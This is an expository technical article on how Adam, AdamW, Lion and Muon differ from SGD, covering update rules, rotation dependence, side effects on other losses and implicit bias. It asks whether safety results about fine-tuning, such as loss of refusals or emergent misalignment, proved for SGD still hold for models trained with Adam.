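# Do safety results about neural network training hold when SGD is replaced by Adam?

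## Why are results about training proved for SGD when models are trained with Adam?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts the weights to make the network do well on examples. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model does. For a language model, it is usually the average negative log-probability that the model gave to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually came next. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. An optimizer is a rule for using gradients to change the weights.

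The simplest such rule in wide use is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). At each step, SGD draws a mini-batch, a small random sample of the training data, computes the gradient on it, and moves every weight downhill by its slope times the learning rate, a small number shared by the whole network. If the steps become infinitely small and the gradient is computed on all the data, the jagged path of the weights becomes a smooth curve called the gradient flow. Much of the theory of training dynamics, meaning how a model's weights and behaviour change step by step, concerns either SGD or gradient flow.

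Much of what researchers have proved about how training affects a model's safety is about SGD, but engineers rarely use SGD to train large language models. They mostly use Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of that weight's gradients, or its close variant AdamW. Lately they have also used Muon, which works on whole weight matrices.

### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in stages, each starting from the previous stage's weights. The first stage, pretraining, takes most of the computing power. During it, the model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of text. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six fully open models, says the largest, with 375 billion parameters, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. Mid-training often follows, using the same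 task on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of documents.

Post-training, loosely called fine-tuning, comes next. In supervised fine-tuning the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning the model produces its own answers or actions, a program or a second model grades them, and the update makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The order varies. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a series of open models post-trained with supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. The K2 Team began the post-training of its largest model with reinforcement learning in five separate domains, merged the five resulting models, and finished with supervised fine-tuning.

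Full fine-tuning changes every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights, adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix, and trains only the thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and a LoRA rank of 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA is appealing because it uses less memory. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025) say that ordinary full fine-tuning with Adam needs 16 bytes per model parameter and LoRA needs around 2, though they note that LoRA often performs worse.

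### The optimizers in current use

AdamW is still the usual choice. The K2 Team used it to pretrain and mid-train all six of its models. NVIDIA used it for the models in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), and changed only the learning-rate schedule of the Super recipe for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). Reports tend to be vaguer about the optimizer in post-training, which matters most for safety. One exception is *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which reran the later training stages of OLMo 2, an open model with one billion parameters, under controlled conditions. It used AdamW for mid-training, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

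Muon has replaced Adam for most of the weights in several of the largest open models. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes pretraining a one-trillion-parameter model with a variant called MuonClip, and in July 2026 Kimi announced the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, trained with a version of Muon that treats each attention head separately. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a 1.6-trillion-parameter model with Muon. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary source, Zhipu also pretrained GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 with Muon.

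However, these models are still partly trained with AdamW. DeepSeek kept it for the embedding table (which turns tokens into vectors), the prediction head (the last layer, which turns vectors back into token probabilities), the normalization weights and a few other parameters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses a third method for the embeddings and the head, and keeps AdamW only for the normalization weights and other parameters that are not matrices.

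Muon's advantage over AdamW is less certain than its adoption suggests. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* repeats the claim that Muon is roughly twice as efficient. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) reports that Muon with ordinary weight decay saves about 10% of tokens at 1.2 billion parameters. In the small-scale benchmark of *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon reached a lower test loss than AdamW in all 20 paired runs on equal data. But AdamW did better on the language models when compared by training time, because the reference implementation of Muon spent more than half of that time in the optimizer. AdamW is unlikely to disappear soon. All of this evidence comes from developers who publish their training recipes, and outsiders can only infer which optimizer the leading closed models use.

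### How far SGD lags

Developers could remove the mismatch with theory by switching to SGD, but Zhao, Morwani and colleagues (2025) found in *Deconstructing What Makes a Good Optimizer for Autoregressive Language Models* that it trained language models less well than Adam. They trained models of 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters on web text, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter, with five optimizers: Adam, SGD with momentum (a running average of past gradients), Adafactor, Lion and Signum. They tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer, then varied the other settings one at a time. Adam, Adafactor, Lion and Signum reached nearly the same validation loss and worked over a similar range of learning rates. SGD reached a higher loss and worked over a narrower range, even with a heavier momentum setting than the others. The ranking did not change when they trained the smallest model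 four times longer or removed two stabilizing devices from the architecture.

Signum succeeds even though it keeps only the sign of the averaged gradient in each coordinate, so most of Adam's advantage doesn't seem to depend on the gradient's size. Zhao and colleagues also built a coarser Adam with a single scale per layer, and found that adaptive scaling was needed mainly in the last layer and the normalization parameters. DeepSeek kept AdamW for those same parts when it switched to Muon.

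The main comparisons in that study all used batches of 256 sequences, and later work has shown that the results depend strongly on batch size. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) reports that SGD can match Adam on the same number of tokens if the batch is small enough and momentum and gradient clipping are well set. Marek and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model using SGD with a batch of one sequence and no momentum, and it matched an AdamW baseline. However, the baseline used default settings, while SGD's learning rate was chosen from four options. When both optimizers were tuned on a 124-million-parameter model, SGD did slightly worse.

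*Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap* (Zhang, Islamov and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest study so far, covering text, images, genomes and molecules. On a 50-million-parameter language model at a batch size of 1,024, the best SGD run ended with a loss about 8% above Adam's. Using Adam only for the prediction head closed 69% of that gap. Using it only for the normalization layers closed very little, but using it for both left a difference of only 1.5%. Across the settings studied, the advantage moved from SGD towards Adam as batches grew, and the batch size at which Adam overtook SGD depended on both the data and the architecture. No single cause accounted for the gap between the optimizers. SGD beat Adam by about 12% on one vision transformer, a network of the same family as language models.

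Large-scale pretraining uses batch sizes far on Adam's side of the crossover. The K2 Team trained its largest model on 34 million tokens per step, 256 times as many as Zhao and colleagues used. Fine-tuning often uses small batches and several passes over a small dataset, and the two optimizers perform more similarly under those conditions. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small model for 80 passes over 10 million tokens, both SGD and Adam brought the loss close to zero, though SGD took longer. In a single pass over a billion tokens, SGD stayed behind. Neither run was fine-tuning in the usual sense, but together they suggest that SGD can usually fit a fine-tuning dataset. Reaching the same loss does not show that SGD changes the model in the same ways as Adam, however.

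### Why proofs keep to SGD

Theorists know that developers use Adam, but they analyze SGD because it has properties that make proofs short. The most useful is that its step is linear in the gradient. The step on a mini-batch is the average of the steps that each example would produce alone, so each example's contribution can be separated from the rest. A step's effect on other quantities is also easy to calculate. If the loss on task A has gradient g_A and the loss on task B has gradient g_B, then a small SGD step on A with learning rate η changes the loss on B by about −η (g_A · g_B). The sign of the inner product determines whether the loss on B falls or rises, and many arguments about the side effects of fine-tuning have this form.

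A model with two weights shows how the argument can break when only the optimizer changes. Let g_A = (10, 1) and g_B = (1, −5). The inner product is 10 − 5 = 5, so an SGD step on A lowers the loss on B by 5η. A sign step, which keeps only the sign of each coordinate, is a reasonable simplification of Adam. It moves both weights down by η, and the loss on B changes by −η(1 − 5) = 4η, so it rises instead of falling.

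SGD without momentum also keeps no state between steps. Its next step depends only on the current weights and batch, so a theorem can start from the weights θ alone. Adam keeps an optimizer state, which consists of running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. Two models with identical weights can therefore move differently on the same batch if their optimizer states differ. This matters in practice. The rerun of OLMo 2, for example, began mid-training by loading the saved AdamW state along with the weights. With that rerun's decay settings, a squared gradient loses half its influence after about 14 steps in mid-training but about 690 steps in fine-tuning.

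The remaining convenience is that SGD does not depend on how one draws the axes. Rotate the coordinates of weight space, and the path of SGD rotates with them unchanged. A theorist may therefore pick whichever axes make the problem easiest, commonly the directions in which the curvature of the loss separates into independent parts, solve each part alone, and rotate back. Adam rescales along the particular axes that the network's weights happen to define, so it loses this freedom. In the toy case, turning the axes until g_A lies along the first one makes the sign step point straight along g_A, and the loss on B falls again. (The independence covers rotations only. Stretching an axis changes SGD's path as well.)

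Gradient flow has all three properties and also removes the learning rate. The loss never rises along the flow, because its rate of change is minus the squared length of the gradient.

Some theory addresses adaptive steps, usually by analysing a different optimizer in place of Adam. Zhang and colleagues, for example, analysed sign steps with momentum to predict their crossover. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues give this substitution some support. Signum, which takes sign steps with momentum, behaved very similarly to Adam when Adam's two averages decayed at the same rate, and the usual settings for language models are close to that.

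### What a change of optimizer can alter

A result about training is relevant to safety if it concerns whether training instils, preserves, removes or spreads harmful behaviour, or whether developers can trace where that behaviour came from. For example, fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Training on a narrow flawed task, such as writing insecure code, can make a model broadly malicious (emergent misalignment). A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs can pick up a trait of the teacher that the outputs never mention (subliminal learning). Preference training can lower the probability of the answers it is meant to favour (likelihood displacement).

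For any such result, replacing SGD with Adam raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whether each step of the proof still holds with the new update rule, whether the effect still appears in models trained with Adam, and whether its size or direction changes.

A proof that relies on the inner product above does not, as written, hold for Adam, but the effect it explains may still occur under Adam. Often we already know that it does. As the *Hitchhiker's Guide* notes, most training frameworks default to AdamW, so an experimenter who sees an effect in a fine-tuned language model has probably seen it under AdamW, whatever the accompanying theorem assumes. The danger is then real even if the theorem's explanation of it is in doubt. A guarantee that some kind of fine-tuning does no harm is a bigger problem for safety work if it was proved for SGD and never tested with another optimizer.

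Size and direction are the hardest to measure fairly. An optimizer that has learned less of the new task has usually changed the old model less, and this alone makes it look safer. SGD at an unsuitable batch size has this problem. A useful experiment therefore makes a matched-loss comparison, training with each optimizer to the same loss on the new task and then checking what else has changed.

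## How does an Adam step differ from an SGD step?

SGD uses the same learning rate for every weight, so weights with large gradients move far and weights with small gradients barely move. Adam rescales each weight's step, which removes most of these differences and changes the direction of the overall step as well as its length.

### The update rules

In the table, θ stands for the weights, g for the gradient on the current batch and η for the learning rate. An arrow means the value on the right replaces the one on the left. Squares, roots, divisions and signs apply to each coordinate separately.

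| Optimizer | What it keeps between steps | Step |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | nothing | θ ← θ − ηg |
| SGD with momentum | m ← μm + g | θ ← θ − ηm |
| RMSProp | v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g² | θ ← θ − ηg / (√v + ε) |
| Adam | m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, and v as in RMSProp | θ ← θ − ηm̂ / (√v̂ + ε) |
| AdamW | m and v as in Adam | θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − ηm̂ / (√v̂ + ε) |
| Lion | m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g, refreshed after the step | θ ← (1 − ηλ)θ − η sign(β₁m + (1 − β₁)g) |
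| Muon | M ← μM + G | W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηcUVᵀ, where M = UΣVᵀ |

The running averages m and v are the first and second moments. The constants μ, β₁ and β₂ lie between 0 and 1 and set how slowly past gradients fade from the averages. The small constant ε prevents division by zero, and λ sets the strength of weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. Adam's averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first, so at step t Adam uses the corrected values m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ). *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) recommends η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. Developers of language models often lower β₂ to 0.95.

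AdamW differs from Adam only in its weight decay, which shrinks the weights directly. The older method adds a penalty on their squared size to the loss. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) proved that the two methods are equivalent with SGD, once the coefficient is adjusted for the learning rate, but not with Adam. Adam applies the same division to the penalty's gradient as to the rest of the gradient, so weights with large gradients shrink less than the others. AdamW shrinks all weights at the same rate, which reduced relative test error on image classification by about 15%. The table follows PyTorch, the standard software library, where the decay depends on the product ηλ, as *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) notes. The decay pulls weights towards zero, not towards their values before fine-tuning.

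Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) found Lion through an automated search, described in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*. They started from AdamW, mutated its code many thousands of times, and simplified the best program they found. Apart from weight decay, Lion moves every weight by exactly the learning rate, η. Its overall step is larger than Adam's at the same learning rate, so Lion needs a smaller learning rate.

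Muon works on a whole weight matrix W with gradient matrix G. Any matrix M factors as UΣVᵀ, where U and V hold perpendicular directions of unit length and Σ holds the singular values, which measure how strongly M stretches along each direction. Muon discards Σ, so every direction present in M gets about the same weight. PyTorch's *Muon* does this without computing the factors. It applies the polynomial 3.4445σ − 4.775σ³ + 2.0315σ⁵ five times to all the singular values at once. Singular values of 1 and 0.01 both become about 0.70. The factor c corrects for the shape of the matrix.

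SGD, sign descent and Muon each take the step that lowers the loss fastest for a given size of step, but they measure size differently. SGD's step, along the gradient, is fastest when size means ordinary Euclidean length. A sign step is fastest when size means the largest change to any single weight, as Xie, Mohamadi and Li (2025) point out in *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-Geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity*. Muon's step is fastest when size means the largest singular value of the change to a matrix, according to *Gram Newton-Schulz*.

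### When Adam takes a sign step

At Adam's first step, m = (1 − β₁)g and v = (1 − β₂)g². Bias correction divides out both factors, leaving m̂ = g and v̂ = g². Each weight therefore moves by −ηg / (|g| + ε), which is approximately −η times the sign of g when |g| is much larger than ε. With ε = 10⁻⁸, a gradient of 10⁻⁶ moves its weight by 0.99η, and a gradient of 10⁻⁸ moves it by 0.5η. For gradients much smaller than ε, the step is roughly proportional to the gradient, as in SGD. In practice, training runs usually raise the learning rate gradually from near zero, so the first step is tiny. A run that loads a saved optimizer state does not begin with a sign step.

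Later steps differ from a sign step mainly because of noise. *Dissecting Adam* (Balles and Hennig, 2017) ignores ε and rewrites Adam's step as sign(m) · η / √(1 + r), where r = (v − m²) / m². Here r estimates the variance of a weight's gradient across batches, divided by the square of its mean. If the gradient is the same on every batch, r is 0 and the weight moves by the full η. If the gradient's standard deviation is three times the size of its mean, r is 9 and the weight moves by about 0.32η.

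The noise is large in practice. A pure sign step has a root-mean-square size of 1 per weight (in units of η). *AdaMuon* (2025) gives Adam's typical value as about 0.2, and one of PyTorch's settings for Muon scales its steps to match. If the gradients were independent noise with no signal, the value would be about √((1 − β₁) / (1 + β₁)), which is 0.23 when β₁ = 0.9. Much of each Adam step in pretraining may therefore be noise that later steps cancel. The average step is roughly η times the mean gradient divided by the gradient's root-mean-square size. When noise dominates, this average is proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio, so its size is no longer the same for every weight. The sign step is thus the low-noise limit of Adam, and it describes large batches better than small ones.

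Researchers disagree about how much is lost by keeping only the signs. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) compared Adam with variants that isolated its sign part and its noise-dependent part, and all performed similarly, which agrees with the results of Zhao and colleagues on Signum. But in *Why Adam Works Better with β1 = β2*, Fernández-Hernández, Pérez-Corral and colleagues (2026) cite large-scale experiments by Orvieto and Gower in which the signed variants consistently did worse than Adam on language models. Theorems about sign steps are therefore decent evidence about Adam, but they don't prove that Adam behaves the same way.

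Adam's step also differs from a sign step when the gradient's size is changing, because v responds more slowly than m. Fernández-Hernández and colleagues showed that, for a smoothly changing gradient, Adam's step is to first order a sign step multiplied by 1 + (τ₂ − τ₁)δ, where τ₁ and τ₂ are the memory lengths of m and v, and δ is the gradient's relative growth per step. With the default settings, τ₁ is about 10 steps and τ₂ is about 1,000. If a gradient shrinks by 0.01% per step, Adam's step is therefore about 10% shorter than a sign step. The correction is zero when β₁ = β₂.

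Rare gradients have the opposite effect. Suppose a weight has had zero gradient for thousands of steps, as the embedding of a very rare token might, and then receives one gradient of any size. Under the default settings, the weight moves by about 3.2η on that step and keeps moving as m decays, for a total of about 32η. With β₂ = 0.95, the total is about 6η. SGD without momentum would move the weight once, by η times the gradient.

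### Small gradients and rescaled losses

Suppose one weight has a gradient of 10 on every batch and another has a gradient of 0.001. After 100 steps at learning rate η, SGD has moved the first by 1,000η and the second by 0.1η, while Adam has moved both by 100η. Adam can therefore move a weight that barely affects the training loss as far as one with a large effect, provided that the small gradient keeps the same sign and is large relative to its noise. This can cause side effects, because a weight that barely affects the fine-tuning task may strongly affect the model's other behavior.

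Multiplying the loss by a constant multiplies every gradient, and therefore every SGD step, by that constant. Adam divides m̂ by √v̂, and both scale by the same factor, so its steps change only through ε. Kingma and Ba listed this insensitivity to scale among the method's advantages because it makes a good learning rate easier to guess.

The cancellation is complete only if the constant applies from the start. If someone multiplies the loss by 10 in the middle of a run with steady gradients and the default settings, m adjusts within a few dozen steps but v takes thousands, so Adam's steps grow to about 5.2 times their usual length before shrinking back. After 1,000 steps they are still about 25% longer than usual, and many fine-tuning runs end before the steps return to normal. Kingma and Ba give 3.2η as the upper limit on a step at these settings, but that limit holds for a single isolated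 gradient, and a lasting jump can exceed it.

Adam's scale invariance also does not apply to the balance between two terms in a loss. If a developer trains on a task loss plus a safety penalty, doubling the penalty's coefficient changes the direction of the combined gradient, and so changes Adam's step. If an SGD run uses gradient clipping and clips every gradient to the same total length, scaling up the whole loss makes no difference to SGD either, though the two optimizers would still step in different directions.

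### Rotating the parameter space

*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof that rotating the coordinates leaves SGD unaffected. Let R be a rotation, and define a rotated loss whose value at Rθ equals the original loss at θ. If g is the gradient of the original loss at θ, the gradient of the rotated loss at Rθ is Rg. With learning rate η, SGD therefore moves from Rθ to Rθ − ηRg = R(θ − ηg), which is the rotated copy of the point it would have reached on the original loss. The argument also holds with momentum, but it fails for Adam because Adam divides each coordinate by its own number, and dividing before rotating gives a different result from rotating first.

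The same researchers measured the effect on Adam by computing gradients, rotating them, computing Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotating that step back before applying it. A rotation matrix for the whole network would be too large to store, so they combined many small rotations with shuffles of the coordinates. A random rotation of the whole parameter space slowed training by 16% on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, and by 96% on a small vision transformer. It slowed training very little on ResNet-50, an older image network on which SGD has always been competitive.

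Xie and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-2, and rotated Adam did worse than even AdaSGD, a variant of SGD that uses a single adaptive scale for the whole network. They also tested a bowl-shaped loss with 1,000 weights. With both averages switched off, Adam's mean loss after 100 steps was 0.00022 when the bowl lined up with the axes and 0.00978 under the most disruptive of four rotations. AdaSGD reached 0.00887 regardless of rotation. With the averages on, Adam beat AdaSGD even under the worst rotation, so alignment with the axes does not explain all of Adam's speed on that problem.

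Some rotations don't harm Adam's performance. When Maes and colleagues mixed only the weights feeding into the same output neuron, GPT-2 trained as well as before or slightly better. Adam improved markedly when they rotated each layer into the directions of its gradient's singular vectors, which they updated every 200 steps. This second result suggests a connection with Muon, because the gradient matrix is diagonal with positive entries in singular-vector coordinates. Its sign is therefore the identity matrix, and rotating the identity back gives UVᵀ, which is Muon's step without momentum. Rotating a matrix's rows or columns rotates Muon's step in the same way, but this does not hold for rotations that mix entries arbitrarily.

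In the published version of the rotation study, Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025) conclude that existing theoretical assumptions about coordinates do not predict how Adam behaves under different kinds of rotation. They propose the orthogonality of the update as a more promising indicator.

### What a step does to a second loss

The inner-product rule for SGD's side effects extends to the other optimizers once it includes their rescaling. Let g be the gradient of the task loss and s the gradient of a second loss, for instance one that is low when the model refuses harmful requests. A small change Δθ in the weights changes the second loss by about s · Δθ. Leaving out momentum and weight decay, each optimizer in the table takes a step of the form Δθ = −ηDg, where D is the preconditioner, the matrix that rescales the gradient. Substituting gives

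change in the second loss ≈ −η (s · Dg).

For SGD, D is the identity, so we get the plain inner product. For a sign step, D is a diagonal matrix with entries 1/|gᵢ|. For Adam, the diagonal entries are 1/(√v̂ᵢ + ε). If Adam uses momentum, m̂ also replaces g, so the change depends on earlier batches too.

As an invented example, suppose the task loss has gradient g = (1, 0.1) and the second loss has gradient s = (0.1, −1). Then s · g = 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so an SGD step leaves the second loss unchanged to first order. A sign step replaces g with (1, 1), and s · (1, 1) = 0.1 − 1 = −0.9, so the second loss rises by 0.9η. The rise comes from the second weight, which has little effect on the task loss but the largest effect on the second loss. SGD moves this weight by only 0.1η, while the sign step moves it by η.

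A smaller learning rate doesn't fix this. The sign step lowers the task loss by 1.1η and SGD lowers it by 1.01η, so for each unit the task loss falls, the sign step raises the second loss by 0.82 units, while SGD doesn't raise it. The example also works for Muon, with c = 1 and no momentum, if the two pairs of numbers are the diagonal entries of 2 × 2 matrices. Muon's step is then the identity matrix, and the second loss again rises by 0.9η.

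Many arguments that fine-tuning is harmless rest on a claim that task gradients are perpendicular to the directions that matter for safety. Under Adam, that claim has to hold for Dg, which does not follow from its holding for g. A stronger condition is sufficient under Adam, namely that g and s never have opposite signs in any coordinate. Every term in s · Dg is then zero or positive for any diagonal D with positive entries, so to first order the second loss cannot rise. Real gradients over millions of weights will rarely satisfy this condition. The formula also allows Adam to do less harm than SGD, for example when the conflict lies in the few weights with very large task gradients. Measurements are needed to show which case is typical.

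### Competing explanations of Adam's advantage

Researchers have proposed at least four explanations for why Adam's steps are better than SGD's for the training loss, even if they can be worse for other losses.

The oldest explanation for why Adam often trains faster than SGD is that the loss curves more sharply in some directions than in others. SGD must keep its single learning rate small enough for the most sharply curved direction, so it makes slow progress along the flat ones. Yushun Zhang and colleagues argued that this problem is especially severe in transformers, because curvature differs so much between their types of layer. Adam can take steps of a suitable size in each type.

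Frederik Kunstner and colleagues instead attributed Adam's advantage over SGD to rare tokens. A few tokens make up much of any text, and most are rare. SGD lowers the loss on common tokens quickly and on rare tokens slowly, because rare tokens contribute little to the average gradient. Adam's rescaling compensates for this, so the loss on rare tokens falls faster than it does with SGD.

One explanation for Adam's advantage over SGD is that noise occasionally produces extreme gradients, which disrupt SGD but have less effect on Adam because of its division. However, Kunstner and colleagues found that Adam kept its advantage when every step used the full dataset, which removes sampling noise. Adam's gains at larger batch sizes also count against the simplest form of this explanation, since larger batches have less noise.

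The coordinate explanation starts from the rotation experiments. Rotating the axes changes how Adam trains but not how SGD does, so no property of the loss that survives rotation can fully explain the difference between them. Xie and colleagues proposed a measure of curvature that depends on the axes. In GPT-2 it was 2.4 for Adam, 4.2 for AdaSGD and 14.4 for rotated Adam, and the methods with lower values trained faster. Balles and Hennig had earlier shown on simple quadratic losses that sign steps do best when curvature is very uneven and also lines up with the axes. In *Adam or Gauss-Newton?*, Liu, Bansal and colleagues compared Adam with methods that use explicit estimates of curvature. Their results complicate the coordinate explanation, because on full batches Adam outperformed these methods in some cases whatever the choice of axes. Under noisy gradients, it behaved much like one of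 them.

A controlled 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues tested several of these ideas against each other and found none sufficient. They trained a model on human DNA, using a vocabulary of five symbols in nearly equal proportions so that there were no rare tokens, and SGD still ended about 11% behind Adam. On a molecular task with no tokens to predict, SGD's final error was about 20% worse than Adam's. Conversely, on an image dataset with many rare classes, where Kunstner and colleagues had seen a clear advantage for Adam, a modernized network with gradient clipping closed about 93% of the gap.

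Architecture mattered just as much, but no single component accounted for its effect. Replacing a language model's attention layers with convolutions widened Adam's lead over SGD from 8% to about 10%. The researchers then changed ResNet-50 one piece at a time, on a fixed set of images, starting from a version where SGD led by 13%. A different normalization layer cut that lead to about 7%, a smoother activation function put Adam ahead by half a percent, and a different type of convolution widened Adam's lead to about 12%.

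Their theoretical model, which combines curvature, coordinates and noise, compares sign steps with SGD steps of fixed length. It uses two measures of how fast the gradient can change, one suited to each kind of step. The ratio of the two lies between 1 and the number of weights, d. If the ratio exceeds the cube root of d, the model predicts that SGD does better at every batch size. If the ratio is lower, the model predicts that sign steps do better, either at every batch size or only on large batches, with SGD better on small ones. Very uneven curvature along the axes keeps the ratio low, which suits Adam. All three patterns appeared in the experiments. Adam did better on DNA from a batch size of one upwards, SGD did better on ResNet-50 even at a batch size of 65,536, and in most other settings SGD did better on small batches and Adam on large ones. The study did not include Muon.

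## Which of many possible solutions does each optimizer reach?

A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit the examples in many ways, and the resulting models can give different outputs for inputs outside the training set. These models have about the same training loss, so which one training reaches depends on the starting weights and on the optimizer's implicit bias, its tendency to reach one kind of solution rather than another. Fine-tuning data rarely covers every situation in which a model might do harm, so the model's behaviour in the situations left out depends partly on this bias.

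A simple example is a linear model, w·x, trained to output 1 on the single point x = (2, 1). Every pair of weights on the line 2w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits this point exactly. The pair with the smallest Euclidean norm (ordinary length) is (0.4, 0.2), and the pair with the smallest max-norm (the size of the largest weight) is (1/3, 1/3). Starting from zero, gradient descent reaches (0.4, 0.2) because its gradient is always a multiple of (2, 1). Sign steps from the same starting point, which approximate Adam's steps when there is little noise, move both weights equally and reach (1/3, 1/3).

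The two models agree perfectly on the training data, but on the new input (1, −1.5) the first outputs 0.1 and the second about −0.17. If the sign of the output decides the class, they put this input in different classes.

### Margins

Most theory about implicit bias concerns linear classifiers on separable data, which some linear classifier can label without error. Each example x has a label y of +1 or −1, and its logistic loss for weights w is log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). Scaling up the weights of a perfect classifier always lowers this loss, so the weights keep growing during training without reaching a minimum, and only their direction can converge.

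The margin of a classifier w is the smallest value of y w·x in the dataset divided by the size of w, so it depends on how one measures size. In the example above, (0.4, 0.2) has the larger Euclidean margin (2.24 against 2.12), but (1/3, 1/3) has the larger max-norm margin (3 against 2.5).

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that gradient descent tends to the direction with the largest Euclidean margin from any starting point, if the learning rate is small enough. The loss on an example falls exponentially as y w·x grows, so eventually only the examples closest to the decision boundary contribute much to the gradient. Later steps are nearly weighted sums of those examples, and they add up until the starting weights no longer affect the direction. The resulting direction satisfies the conditions for the largest Euclidean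 margin.

Convergence to the best margin is very slow. After t steps the loss is of order 1/t, but the gap to the best margin is of order 1/log t. Halving the gap therefore requires roughly squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that Adam converges to the largest max-norm margin instead. They assumed full batches, ε = 0, β₁ ≤ β₂ and a learning rate η that decays to zero slowly enough for its sum to diverge. Both of Adam's averages then come to track the current gradient, so its steps approach those of sign gradient descent. Let γ be the largest max-norm margin that any classifier can achieve. Once the loss is small, each step raises the smallest y w·x by at least about γη, while the largest absolute weight grows by at most η per step on average. The ratio of the smallest y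 w·x to the largest absolute weight therefore approaches γ.

Adam also converges faster than gradient descent. With a suitable learning-rate schedule, the guaranteed upper bound on its remaining gap shrinks roughly as the inverse cube root of the number of steps, so halving the bound takes about eight times as many steps. In an experiment with 50 random points in 50 dimensions, gradient descent approached the largest Euclidean margin within a million steps, and Adam approached the largest max-norm margin. The researchers chose this dataset from a set of ten because the two directions differed most on it.

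### The effect of ε and batch size

An earlier theorem by Wang and colleagues seems to contradict this one. They proved that Adam with any fixed positive ε tends to the solution with the largest Euclidean margin, as gradient descent does. This happens because the gradients fall far below ε as the loss approaches zero, and Adam's step then becomes proportional to the gradient.

Both theorems are correct, but they describe different stages of training. In *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, Fan and Szepesvári (2026) worked out how long each stage lasts in full-batch training. If the learning rate decays as 1/√t, Adam's updates become gradient-like after a number of steps proportional to (log 1/ε)². Reaching a given Euclidean margin larger than any max-norm solution offers takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε. For ε = 10⁻⁸, (log 1/ε)² is about 340 while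 1/ε is 100 million, although the theorem doesn't specify the constants or the exponent. Reaching the margin takes longer because the weight vector is already long when the updates become gradient-like, and the later, smaller updates turn it slowly.

Their experiments showed the same delay. With ε = 10⁻¹¹, Adam's steps had come within about 6% of pure gradient steps, but Adam still had to close 83% of the gap between the best Euclidean margin of a max-norm solution and the best possible Euclidean margin. The max-norm result therefore describes Adam better over any realistic number of full-batch steps. Neither margin is better in general, and Fan and Szepesvári note that the later turn toward the Euclidean solution can improve or worsen accuracy on new data.

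Batch size is a bigger problem for the max-norm result. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) reports that SGD keeps its Euclidean bias at any batch size, but Adam can lose its max-norm bias when it processes one example at a time. The second moment v then averages the squared gradients of single examples, which differs from squaring the average gradient.

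Their clearest case is a dataset in which all coordinates of any one example have the same absolute value, such as (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2, −2). Every weight then has the same v, so Adam divides every weight's update by the same number. They proved that, under conditions on the learning rate and the loss, Adam with a batch size of one then tends toward the solution with the largest Euclidean margin. On ten random points in 50 dimensions, Adam settled on a third direction, closer to the Euclidean solution than to the max-norm one. On another artificial dataset it reached the max-norm solution, so the implicit bias of small-batch Adam depends on the data.

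Signum keeps its max-norm bias at every batch size if its momentum is close enough to 1, because momentum averages gradients from many examples before Signum takes the sign. For steepest descent without momentum, *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) gives a margin guarantee only when the batch exceeds 4Rn/(γ + 4R), where n is the number of examples and R bounds their size. Since γ cannot be much larger than R, the guarantee requires a batch containing well over half the dataset. This is a sufficient condition, so smaller batches may also work.

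### Deep networks

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends the margin results to some deep networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a number α multiplies its output by α raised to a fixed power. The paper proves that Adam without ε tends towards a max-norm margin solution on smooth homogeneous networks. Muon's margin instead measures the size of the weights by the largest singular value of any weight matrix. When Muon trains the matrices and Adam trains the other weights, as in several current language models, the margin uses the larger of Muon's singular value and Adam's max norm, adjusted for their learning rates.

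The theorem applies to training with infinitely small steps on the full dataset and a decaying learning rate, provided that the direction of the weights converges. Even then, the limit is only guaranteed to satisfy the first-order conditions for a largest margin (the KKT conditions), so it may not have the largest margin overall. Transformers are not homogeneous, because components such as softmax and normalization break the scaling rule.

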